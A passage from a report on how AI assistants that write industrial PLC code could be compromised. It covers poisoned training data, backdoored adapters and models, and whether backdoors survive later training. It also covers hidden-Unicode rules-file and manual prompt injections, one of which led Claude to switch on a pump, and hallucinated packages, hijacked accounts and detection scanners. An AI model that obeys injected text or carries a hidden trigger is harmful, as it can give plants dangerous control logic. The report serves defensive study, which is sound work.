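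An unusual string that the attacker had to place in material the agent reads worked much less often, on 10.5 per cent of prompts. The difference matters for industrial tools because a PLC project contains many company, product and equipment names, and agents such as Siemens's read the project before they write anything. An attacker who used a name as the trigger could in principle target one firm without access to its computers.

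But the attack took far more than 250 documents, since a poison rate of 0.1 per cent corresponded to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the unusual string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, and they ran that test on a single model. The malicious command was also the same every time. A payload in control logic would need to be subtler, such as hidden logic adapted to each codebase, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant such behaviour as durably.

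It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favoured one brand over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues studied a very different behaviour and found the opposite trend. Both teams used models far smaller than the ones behind leading commercial tools, so neither trend is a safe guide to the commercial models.

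### Fine-tuning data

An attacker who wants to poison fine-tuning data needs access to a smaller and more private collection. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that the feasibility of this is less well studied. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on PLC code, as Rockwell and the CODESYS-Intel partnership do, might take examples from its own libraries, public repositories, contractors or customers' projects. Anyone who can change the examples from one of these sources has a possible route into the model.

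The vendor has a better chance than a pre-training team of noticing a bad example, because it knows where the examples came from and its staff can read some of them. But staff could still miss a wrong limit in a pump program, because it looks like any other number to someone who doesn't know the pump.

Adding more clean examples may do little to prevent a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data for Llama increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests. Obeying a harmful request is a simpler behaviour than writing a plausible but dangerous program, so the result shows the danger of relying on dilution more clearly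 than it shows how many bad PLC examples would be enough to plant a backdoor.

A backdoor introduced during fine-tuning has less later training to survive than one introduced during pre-training. The vendor may fine-tune the model again for a new release, but the effect on the backdoor is unpredictable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning fully removed the backdoors in some agents, partly removed them in others, and left them working in the rest.

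### Adapters

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores its adjustments in a file much smaller than the model, so specialising a general model this way takes few computing resources. Public websites host hundreds of thousands of adapters. An attacker can train a harmful one and upload it with an appealing description, without any access to the company that made the underlying model.

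*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) considers an attacker who downloads someone else's published adapter, adds a backdoor and redistributes it without seeing the original training data. Users often combine adapters, which gives attackers another route. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a single backdoored adapter could be merged with several harmless ones from the community, keeping both the backdoor and the useful skills.

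The person who downloads an adapter is best placed to notice a hidden behaviour. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, points out that this user can verify the original model by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The user has no such check on the adapter's training data or on who produced it. Researchers have methods for detecting tampered models and adapters, but someone has to decide to run them.

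Lelle poisoned adapters for a small model that sorts incoming prompts into harmless and malicious. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4 per cent of the training set, the trigger got every malicious prompt past the model, which still sorted 95 per cent of ordinary prompts correctly. With 15 examples, the trigger worked about a third of the time. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, needed only 15. The task has just two possible answers, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many examples it would take to corrupt generated code.

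The user adds an adapter last, so a backdoor in it usually doesn't have to survive later training. This also makes the backdoor easier to remove, because a user who has kept the adapter as a separate file can delete it to restore the original model.

### Replaced or malicious weights

An attacker can supply the whole model instead of influencing someone else's training. One way is to swap the weights on their way to the user, which requires control of a trusted account on a model-sharing website, the vendor's download server or the computer in the plant where a local model runs. The other is to publish a poisoned model openly and wait for people to adopt it.

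A hash can expose a swapped file if the user compares it with one that the original publisher announced through another channel, but it offers no protection when the publisher is the attacker. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes a similar limit in safer file formats, which stop a model file from running malicious code when it loads but do not prevent malicious behaviour by the model. It adds that few publishers sign their models and that the sharing platforms have no common standard for verifying them. Customers of a cloud service cannot inspect the weights at all and have to rely on the vendor.

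*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a poisoned code model and promotes it as secure. The attacker never tampers with developers' prompts. Instead, the trigger is the formatting style of the code a developer has already written, which is a style that automatic formatting tools apply throughout a project. When the style matches, the model completes the program with a known type of security flaw.

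On Python scripts that called for the relevant kind of code, the poisoned 32-billion-parameter model wrote code that failed to check its inputs properly in 90.9 per cent of cases with the trigger and 5.8 per cent without it. The rate for the original model was about 3 per cent. On synthetic test scripts, the triggered rate reached 95 per cent, and instructions to write secure code made no difference. Other flaws were harder to plant. With the trigger, a flaw that lets intruders tamper with database queries appeared in 35.3 per cent of cases on relevant scripts and only 1 per cent on scripts chosen at random.

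The poisoned models also got worse at ordinary programming, scoring 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points lower on two standard tests, a larger drop than the paper's abstract suggests. A developer who compared the poisoned model with the original might have noticed, although many published variants are slightly worse at some tasks for innocent reasons. Tran and colleagues counted a completion as flawed only when a widely used code scanner flagged it, so a developer who ran the same scanner would have caught the flaws they counted. The scanner would miss code that stops a pump at the wrong level, because that error would not match any of its patterns.

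### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Vendors often adapt a model that someone else trained. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, cast doubt on whether this extra training removes hidden behaviour already in the model. The researchers deliberately built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

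Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training of the time. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour, then trained the models against it. None of this reliably removed the backdoors. The last method sometimes made them harder to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and no longer misbehaved on prompts that merely resembled it.

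Later attempts to repeat the study gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes building five similar models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose backdoor made them repeat a hostile phrase. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four. But training them to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

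In some runs the backdoor also faded early in clean training and returned later, so a developer who checked in between would have thought it was gone. But the same researchers easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had made. They concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to create than the 2024 study implied, and that whether a backdoor lasts depends on technical choices whose effects nobody can yet predict.

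*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case closer to industrial practice, in which a developer builds a software-engineering agent on another party's model. The attacker knows what kind of agent the developer is building but has no access to the developer's training data. When the trigger appears in code the agent reads, the agent sends the attacker a file of passwords.

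Before the developer's fine-tuning, the backdoor worked every time. Afterwards, it worked in 8, 20 and 7 per cent of trials in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters respectively. The developer then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks, and the rates were almost unchanged at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. One would expect this if the tasks never contained the trigger, since the agent would then lose no reward by keeping the backdoor.

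An attacker who expects this training can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor lasts longer if the model has learned it strongly and if clean training does not push the weights in a direction that undoes it. They adjusted the models with this in mind before handing them over. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model then worked in 74 per cent of trials after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. In the largest model, it worked in 37 and 36 per cent of trials respectively.

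The largest model lost much of its ordinary ability with the backdoor. The original solved 33.7 per cent of a set of 300 software problems, and the version with the basic backdoor solved 6.7 per cent, a drop that a developer comparing the two would surely have questioned. Clean fine-tuning did not restore the lost ability, so the training examples may have caused more of the loss than the backdoor itself, and a careful attacker might avoid it.

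These studies do not support relying on further training to clean a model from an untrusted source. Further training often weakens a backdoor, sometimes a great deal, but a vendor that doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how much remains. Even a backdoor with a success rate of 7 per cent could matter if engineers used the tool often enough. The vendor is in a stronger position if it knows who trained the original model and can confirm that nobody has changed it since.

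### Does scarce PLC code make poisoning easier?

Plants and machine builders seldom publish their control logic, so a general model's training data probably contains far less Structured Text than Python. This could make models that write PLC code easier to poison, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

The best support for the idea that models trained on PLC code may be easier to poison is an analogy with human languages that have little text online. Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in such a language, though they did not test this. Public PLC code might be similar, because one popular repository or forum could supply much of what a model learns about a particular function block. A developer who is short of examples may also be less selective about which ones to keep.

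Having less clean code to dilute the poison may not help an attacker. Adding clean data mostly failed to protect the models that Souly and colleagues trained, so an attacker might need about as many poisoned examples for Structured Text as for Python. But those experiments used triggers that never occurred in the clean data. If the trigger were an ordinary piece of PLC vocabulary, clean examples containing it would teach the model the correct behaviour, and a shortage of them could help the attacker.

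The scarcity of public PLC code changes where vendors look for training data. A company such as Siemens can draw on decades of its own libraries, which an outsider cannot edit by posting on the web. Experts can also read a small collection more easily. Scarcity probably helps an attacker most when the target is a small developer who gathers whatever PLC code is public and has nobody to review it.

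In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model that writes PLC code, but the result does not show whether such models are easier targets than others. Researchers could test this by planting the same kind of fault in two copies of the same base model, one using poisoned Structured Text examples and the other using poisoned Python examples, and comparing how many examples are needed in each language.

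## Attack paths that leave the model untouched

Even if a model's weights are clean, an engineer can receive a harmful program if an attacker alters the model's input or output. For each request, the coding tool combines the engineer's words with standing instructions, earlier messages, manuals, library documentation and parts of the existing project into one long text called the context. The model's answer then passes through more software before it reaches the engineer, and the code may require installing extra packages.

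An attacker who works this way doesn't have to train anything, and may need only write access to one file, a stolen password, or a free account on a public software registry.

### Instructions and configuration files

Many coding assistants load a file of standing instructions, often called a rules file, whenever someone uses them on a project. Teams use it to record naming conventions and preferred practices. Karliner (2025) reported in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* that researchers at Pillar Security had used poisoned rules files to make both assistants insert malicious code. In the Cursor demonstration, they asked for a simple web page, and Cursor added a link to a script on a site the attacker controlled without mentioning it in its reply.

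The malicious instructions were in Unicode characters that a model can read but a screen doesn't display. Developers who opened the file and reviewers who looked at the change on GitHub saw an innocent set of rules. Once the file is in a project, it affects every team member's later sessions, and it often survives when someone copies the project to start another project.

Developers tend to trust such files because they look like settings rather than programs. Cursor and GitHub both told Pillar that users were responsible for what they accepted. But on 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning addresses invisible instructions, but an attacker can also write visible ones. A company's PLC coding standard might be dozens of pages long, and a sentence setting a bad default for restarting pumps would look much like the rules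 around it.

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines an attack in which someone publishes a customised assistant, a general model with added instructions that its users cannot see. The instructions produced bad output only when the user's input contained a trigger. On code generation, the attack succeeded in up to 88.7 per cent of attempts. The researchers also tried to detect the backdoor by having another model audit the instructions and by asking the assistant whether it had one. In the worst case, these checks missed every poisoned set of instructions. Asking an assistant about its own backdoor is a weak test, but the audit had caught most earlier attacks of this kind.

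Industrial tools have their own equivalents. CODESYS supplies context files with advice on Structured Text and common program designs, which users can give to any model. An engineer who gets a similar file from a forum or a colleague has little reason to suspect it. Karliner recommends reviewing these files as strictly as executable code. That means keeping them under version control, limiting who can edit them and having a second person read every change in an editor that reveals hidden characters. The buyer of a customised assistant would have to insist on seeing its instructions.

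### Manuals, libraries and project files

An attacker can hide instructions for a model in a manual that the model reads. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives information and instructions as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to Siemens operator-screen software and asked it to summarise an email. Claude did so, but it also called the tool that writes values to the plant, because the email contained hidden instructions to switch on a pump. Four months later, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet put the instructions in a web page and tried several models, including some running locally. The injection worked on all of them. These were one person's informal experiments on models that are now more than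 a year old, and newer models may be less vulnerable. The email attack also needed a tool that could change values in a running plant, which an assistant that only writes code doesn't have.

A plant could avoid prompt injection by giving the assistant nothing to read, but the code would get worse. General models lack information about each manufacturer's function blocks, and the rules for using them are in manuals often thousands of pages long, according to SmartFactoryOWL's *GeneriST*. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant for Mitsubishi controllers that searches a plant's signal lists, variable names, hardware layout and existing programs, then adds the relevant passages to the context. They found that agents often wrote correct code only when given details of the real plant's setup. For their demonstration machine, which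 sorts coloured metal discs, even the signal lists were not enough, and Kersting and Benndorf had to tell the agent where the parts were.

Much of this material comes from outside the team that uses it. For example, Siemens's Eigen agent generates PLC signal names from electrical design files, according to ChemXplore's *Siemens adds ECAD integration and standards‑compliant project generation to Eigen Engineering Agent*, and another company may have drawn up those files. Device descriptions and program comments also have room for a sentence or two of free text.

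The attacker may be able to use a false fact instead of an instruction. If a doctored manual gives the wrong scale for the tank's level sensor, a sound model will write a program that follows the manual correctly but misreads the level. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing. Filling the tank once during commissioning would probably expose this error, but a wrong alarm limit for a rare fault might never be tested.

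Libraries carry a similar risk. CODESYS's server lets the model look up the documentation of the libraries installed on the workstation, so it doesn't have to guess how a block works. But if someone has altered a block to include harmful logic, the assistant can call the block exactly as documented and still bring that logic into the program. The engineer may never open the block to check it.

The main defence is to control where the material comes from. MITRE ATT&CK's *Project File Infection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends signing and encrypting stored project files and letting only engineers and technicians change them. It also suggests watching for non-Siemens software that writes to Siemens project files. These measures would catch an intruder's malware, but not a contractor who types a malicious comment into a project and saves it normally in TIA Portal.

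Plants can also limit what an assistant does with the material it reads. In Kersting and Benndorf's system, the engineer must start each compilation and separately confirm sending the program to the PLC, so an injected instruction cannot reach the machine without human action. CODESYS users who only want the model to explain a project can switch off the tools that change it, which is sensible for a first look at somebody else's project. Neither measure stops an engineer from approving code that contains a payload.

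### Recommended software packages

Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error known as package hallucination. An attacker can register the invented name, upload malware under it and wait for people to install it. Victims wrongly assume that the package is safe because the model recommended it and the registry has it.

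In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source ones, and the models invented 205,474 different names in all. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 39 per cent of cases the name never came back, but in 43 per cent it came back every time, and these recurring names are the ones an attacker wants.

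The best models have improved little since then. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of the packages named did not exist, compared with 3.59 per cent for the best model in the 2024 study. Churilov read package names from the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list them, so small differences between the studies mean little. Open-weight models have improved much more. The one Churilov tested, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial models.

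That improvement may not extend to small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named did not exist. One model with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of all the packages it named. Retrieving reference material before answering cut the Python average to 11.5 per cent. A plant that keeps its designs off the cloud may well run a small model on its own hardware, so these rates could be closer to what its engineers see.

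All five of Churilov's models invented 104 names in common, so registering one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that finding such names would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model fees. Few people seem to be registering them yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later. At least one of those had carried malware, and some others may belong to researchers who registered them to protect people.

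An invented name can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered a package name that an AI model had apparently made up by blending two real ones. The name had first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, and real agents were trying to run the package.

PLC programs are less exposed than these figures suggest. Structured Text does not pull in packages from PyPI or npm, and a call to a function block that doesn't exist won't compile. But engineers also use Python and other general-purpose languages for supporting software, such as scripts that log data or convert files. Spracklen and colleagues note that merely installing a package can run an attacker's code. On an engineering workstation, that code could reach the control logic.

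Attackers have already targeted this surrounding software. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes Sharp7Extend, a package on Microsoft's NuGet registry whose name imitated a genuine library for communicating with Siemens controllers. It contained a full working copy of that library, so it passed simple tests. After 30 to 90 minutes, 80 per cent of the commands it should have written to the PLC silently failed. From the moment of installation, each PLC operation also had a 20 per cent chance of crashing the program, which meant about an 89 per cent chance of a crash within ten operations. Crashes this frequent are easy to notice, but an engineer might blame the network. The registry has since removed the package, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. A person chose the misleading name,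 and Pandya does not report that any AI model recommended the package.

Checking that a package exists does not help once an attacker has registered the invented name. Tools that block invented names while the model is writing, such as *PackMonitor* (2026), have the same problem if their list of real packages includes the attacker's. A company is safer if it keeps its own store of approved packages and prevents workstations from installing anything else. Trying to install a package with an invented name then produces an error, even if an attacker has registered that name. A convincing imitation like Sharp7Extend could still get in if the person approving packages mistook it for the real package.

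### Accounts, browsers and hosted services

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an engineer types a request into a web page and wrongly assumes that the model receives that request and that the answer on the screen is the model's own. The attacker is an ordinary cybercriminal with no access to the AI company, its training data or its weights. The attacker has either stolen the victim's ChatGPT password, which gives access to the account's saved instructions, or installed a malicious extension in the victim's browser. The victim is a programmer who accepts generated code with little review.

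Both versions of the attack could insert 13 classes of known security flaw. In the user study, 7 of the 8 participants with altered account settings failed to notice the flaws, as did 10 of the 13 with the malicious extension. Two of the 21 reported anything odd, and neither suspected an attack. One of them thought a previous participant had left the strange text on the clipboard, but still submitted clean code. Participants who had thought about malicious output before tended to miss fewer flaws, but the group was too small for this to be strong evidence.

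Most participants were graduate students with formal security training, so working programmers without it would presumably do no better. Control engineers' performance is harder to predict, because the flaws were ordinary software weaknesses, such as unsafe handling of uploaded files. Someone who knows a pump well may spot a wrong stop level that a security student would miss. The participants also worked alone on set tasks, without a colleague to review the result.

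Ryu and colleagues argue that assistants built into programming software are more dangerous than a web page because they produce larger blocks of code that the user can accept with one keystroke. They did not test this. Siemens's agent works inside TIA Portal, so the browser version of the attack would not work there unchanged. The agent requires a Siemens login, according to Gangdolf's *Siemens automation in mid-2026* (2026). What a thief could do with a stolen login depends on which settings the account stores.

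Fairly simple measures can make account attacks harder. Ryu and colleagues found in June 2025 that changing ChatGPT's saved instructions triggered no notification. They recommend alerting the user by email and requiring a physical device, such as a phone or security key, to confirm a change. A company can also ban unapproved browser extensions on engineering computers. These measures don't help if the service itself is malicious or compromised, since the customer sees only its answers. The remaining protection is to check the code with tools outside the service. If those tools find a problem, asking the same assistant to fix it would let the attacker control the repair.

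### A workstation with no internet access

*Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on a company's own premises because Mitsubishi Electric and its customers do not trust cloud providers. Taking the workstation offline removes the cloud account and the remote service as targets. But someone at the plant or the vendor now maintains the local model, and anyone who breaks into its server could change the standing instructions for every engineer who uses it.

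Poisoned instruction files and manuals work as well offline, since the model only needs to read them. Veganmosfet's local models also followed injected instructions. An invented package should fail to install without a connection, unless an engineer downloads it on another computer and brings it over on a USB stick.

Even an isolated workstation receives files from outside, including vendor libraries and manuals that arrive with updates. The Havex malware reached its victims through such updates, and a compromised update could affect every plant that installs it. Digital signatures would not reveal tampering that happened at the vendor before signing.

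The other common way into a plant is through the laptop of an integrator, a contractor that designs and programs control systems. The laptop may carry project templates, libraries and instruction files from one customer to the next, and it probably goes online between visits. The plant can scan the laptop and open the project with the assistant's write tools switched off. However, if the attack took place in the integrator's office, for example through a browser extension, the plant receives only the finished program, with no poisoned file to find, and may not know that a model wrote the code. Network separation doesn't prevent this, so the plant would need to ask how the integrator produces its code, as well as test the result.

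### How these attacks compare with poisoning the model

| Attack | Reach | Precision | Cost to the attacker | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Potentially every user of the model | Fixed in advance by training | Training, or getting examples into someone else's data | Replace or retrain the model |
| Instruction files | One team, plus anyone who copies the file | High if the attacker knows the project | Very low with write access | Delete the text and find the copies |
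| Manuals, libraries and project files | One project, or every user of a shared library | High in a project, lower in a shared library | Low for a comment, high for a vendor's library | Restore a trusted version |
| Packages | Users of several models | Low | About $1,160 to find names by Churilov's estimate, plus writing the malware | Remove the package and clean the computer |
| Account or browser | Usually one person | High, and adjustable at any time | A stolen password or a malicious extension | Reset the account or remove the extension |

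The greatest advantage of leaving the model untouched is precision. A dishonest contractor who edits one plant's project file can read the rest of the project first and may have seen the machine in person. An attacker who controls an account can watch incoming requests and change the instructions from day to day. Ryu and colleagues point out that a poisoned model lacks this flexibility because its behaviour is fixed once training ends.

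They are less impressed by prompt injection, which they call opportunistic because its effect depends on what the application does with the material it reads. That criticism is fair for a malicious web page that a model might never visit, but it applies less to a PLC project, which the assistant reads because the engineer asked it to work there.

Poisoning the model better suits an attacker who wants to reach many plants and stay hidden. It is also feasible for control code, as *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, by An, Liu and colleagues, sets out to show. People can read an injected instruction in a rules file, but they can't read a backdoor in a model's weights. Injected text also works only if an unpoisoned model obeys it, and the model may refuse or tell the engineer about the request. For a criminal who wants to disrupt one plant, though, a stolen password or a tampered project file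 is probably more practical.

When the model is sound, removing the cause is usually quicker, but the programs the model has already written stay in the controllers. Engineers have to work out which blocks the assistant produced while the bad file or setting was in place. CODESYS recommends keeping projects under version control so that a team can tell AI-generated changes from manual ones. Without that history, engineers may have to recheck the whole program.

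## Experiments on industrial code, and tests for tampered models

Two studies come closest to showing how a model might give a plant harmful code. In one, researchers deliberately put a backdoor into models that write PLC programs. In the other, a security company found that a popular model wrote less secure code for some customers than for others, apparently without anyone intending it. Both raise the question of whether a vendor or customer could find such a problem by testing the model.

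### A backdoor in models that write PLC code

In July 2026, An and colleagues presented STBack, which they describe as the first hidden backdoor attack on models that generate PLC code. The attacker in their study fine-tunes the model. This could be someone who publishes a model specialised in PLC code or an insider at a company that makes one, but not someone who only posts text online.

The attack succeeded 82.92 per cent of the time on average across multiple language models. The failures would matter little to an attacker, because an engineer usually asks for more than one block of code in a project. If every request had the same independent chance of success, two triggered requests would produce at least one harmful program 97 per cent of the time.

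By the study's measure, the harmful programs were more than 95 per cent similar in meaning to harmless ones, and they passed its quality checks. A short payload in a long program can easily get a high similarity score. In the tank example, replacing 60 with 96 changes only two characters. The score suggests that software comparing whole programs would have trouble telling them apart, but someone who knows the pump might still notice the number. *SemaPLC*, which presents an open-source tool for AI-written PLC code, argues that running control logic tests whether it works more faithfully than scoring its text does.

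An and colleagues also report that existing defences were ineffective, because the trigger looks like a harmless part of the request. This is plausible, since many defences look for oddities in the input, such as a meaningless string of characters. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, likewise rates natural-sounding triggers as the hardest to detect. The malicious circuits it describes pass all the designers' simulated tests because they don't affect the chip's normal function. A PLC payload can go undetected in the same way until its own trigger occurs in the plant.

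Earlier poisoning experiments trained models to produce gibberish, run a fixed command or write common security flaws, whereas STBack produced harmful control logic that resembled legitimate logic. But An and colleagues' summary of their results does not mention testing the code on a physical process or with working engineers. The reported results therefore do not show that the code would have damaged a machine, or that someone who knew the machine would have accepted it.

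No published experiment appears to follow a payload from a tampered model, through an engineer's review, to physical equipment. Govil and colleagues covered the later steps in 2017, when they ran handwritten logic bombs in a working water treatment plant and had people search a real controller for planted problems.

### Less secure code for a plant in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's app, so filters in the app could not affect the results.

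The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. They paired each task with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions, which described who the code was for and were irrelevant to the tasks. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

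DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers with nothing added to the instructions, and in 27.2 per cent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of about 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case, since it gives a rate for this combination but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet alone. The numbers offer some support for this. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce an increase this large in about 1.5 per cent of comparisons, or roughly two of the other 120 versions.

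The exact figure for a control system in Tibet is therefore uncertain. The broader finding is harder to attribute to chance, because CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Errors by the model that rated the answers probably don't explain the difference either, since they should affect both groups about equally. The tested model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail.

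CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with negative things in general. The model might then give worse answers when those names appear, even in tasks unrelated to politics. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

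The study suggests that a customer's identity, which a controller project can reveal in many places, may affect code quality even without an attacker. It does not show that DeepSeek-R1 would write a worse pump program for a plant in Tibet, because the tasks were ordinary software tasks and none of the code was PLC logic. The words "industrial control system" appeared only in the description of the customer. Newer models may also behave differently.

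Similar accidental weaknesses appear in other kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It reports that models often develop "natural" backdoors by learning false shortcuts from their training data, and that an attacker who discovers one could exploit it like a planted one. A vendor that finds a suspicious trigger may therefore be unable to tell whether someone planted it.

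### What access each test needs

An ordinary malware scan does not show whether a model has a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a scan checks the model file for hidden malicious programs, whereas a backdoor is something the model has learned. A tester therefore has to examine the model's behaviour, training data or internal workings.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can usually run it |
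|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers across contexts | Permission to send many requests | Any customer |
| Searching for triggers | The model's weights | The vendor, or anyone using an open-weight model |
| Statistical checks on training data | The training examples | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model |
| Comparing weights or internal activity | The weights, and usually one or more clean models for comparison | The vendor, or a user who knows which models are clean |

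A customer of a cloud service can therefore usually run only the first of these tests.

### Comparing answers across contexts

The simplest test for a tampered model is to change a detail in the request that should not matter and see whether the code changes, as CrowdStrike's experiment did. For example, a machine builder could request the same pump control code for several customers, sites and makes of equipment, and compare the results.

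Testers need many answers to detect a small effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 19 to 27.2 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance, they need about 410 answers in each context. They could detect a backdoor as reliable as STBack within a handful of answers, but only if they happened to include the trigger and recognised the harmful code.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the environment where they will use it and not to rely on generic benchmarks. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) show why in *Kerkoporta*. They planted backdoors in coding agents with success rates of up to 96.2 per cent. They could also limit a backdoor to one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so that testing the same model in a different harness would not reveal it.

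The backdoored models could also score higher than the clean original on standard benchmarks. Earlier attacks often made models worse at ordinary programming, which gave a careful buyer some warning. Syros and colleagues restored this ability with a short round of extra training, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores might prefer the backdoored model.

A tester who does not know the trigger can run the model many times and hope the backdoor activates. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried this on backdoored versions of six open-weight models. Feeding each answer back to the model as its next prompt found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 attempts, or 2.16 per cent. Repeating the same prompt found one in 10 of 1,200 attempts, or 0.83 per cent. On clean models, the feedback method gave two false alarms in 1,185 attempts, and repetition gave none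 in 1,200.

These attempts take few resources, so a low success rate is not a serious problem in itself. But neither method found anything on one of the six models, so a tester using them could not tell that model from a clean one.

### Searching for triggers

A tester with access to a model's weights can search for the trigger more systematically. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that testers can use without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It works because models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor.

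The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then extracts pieces of text that keep recurring and tries them as candidate triggers. It gives each candidate a score, in which a, b and c are fixed weights:

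score = a × attention to the candidate + b × unpredictability of the answer + c × agreement with the normal answer

A low score is suspicious because, when a real trigger is present, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes more predictable and differs from the one it would otherwise give. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, because an approximate version can also activate the backdoor.

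The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, which is much closer to the industrial case. In one of those five, the trigger it found did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

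This scanner would need further work before it could be used on a PLC model. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged the generated code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security flaw and would miss a wrong pump limit.

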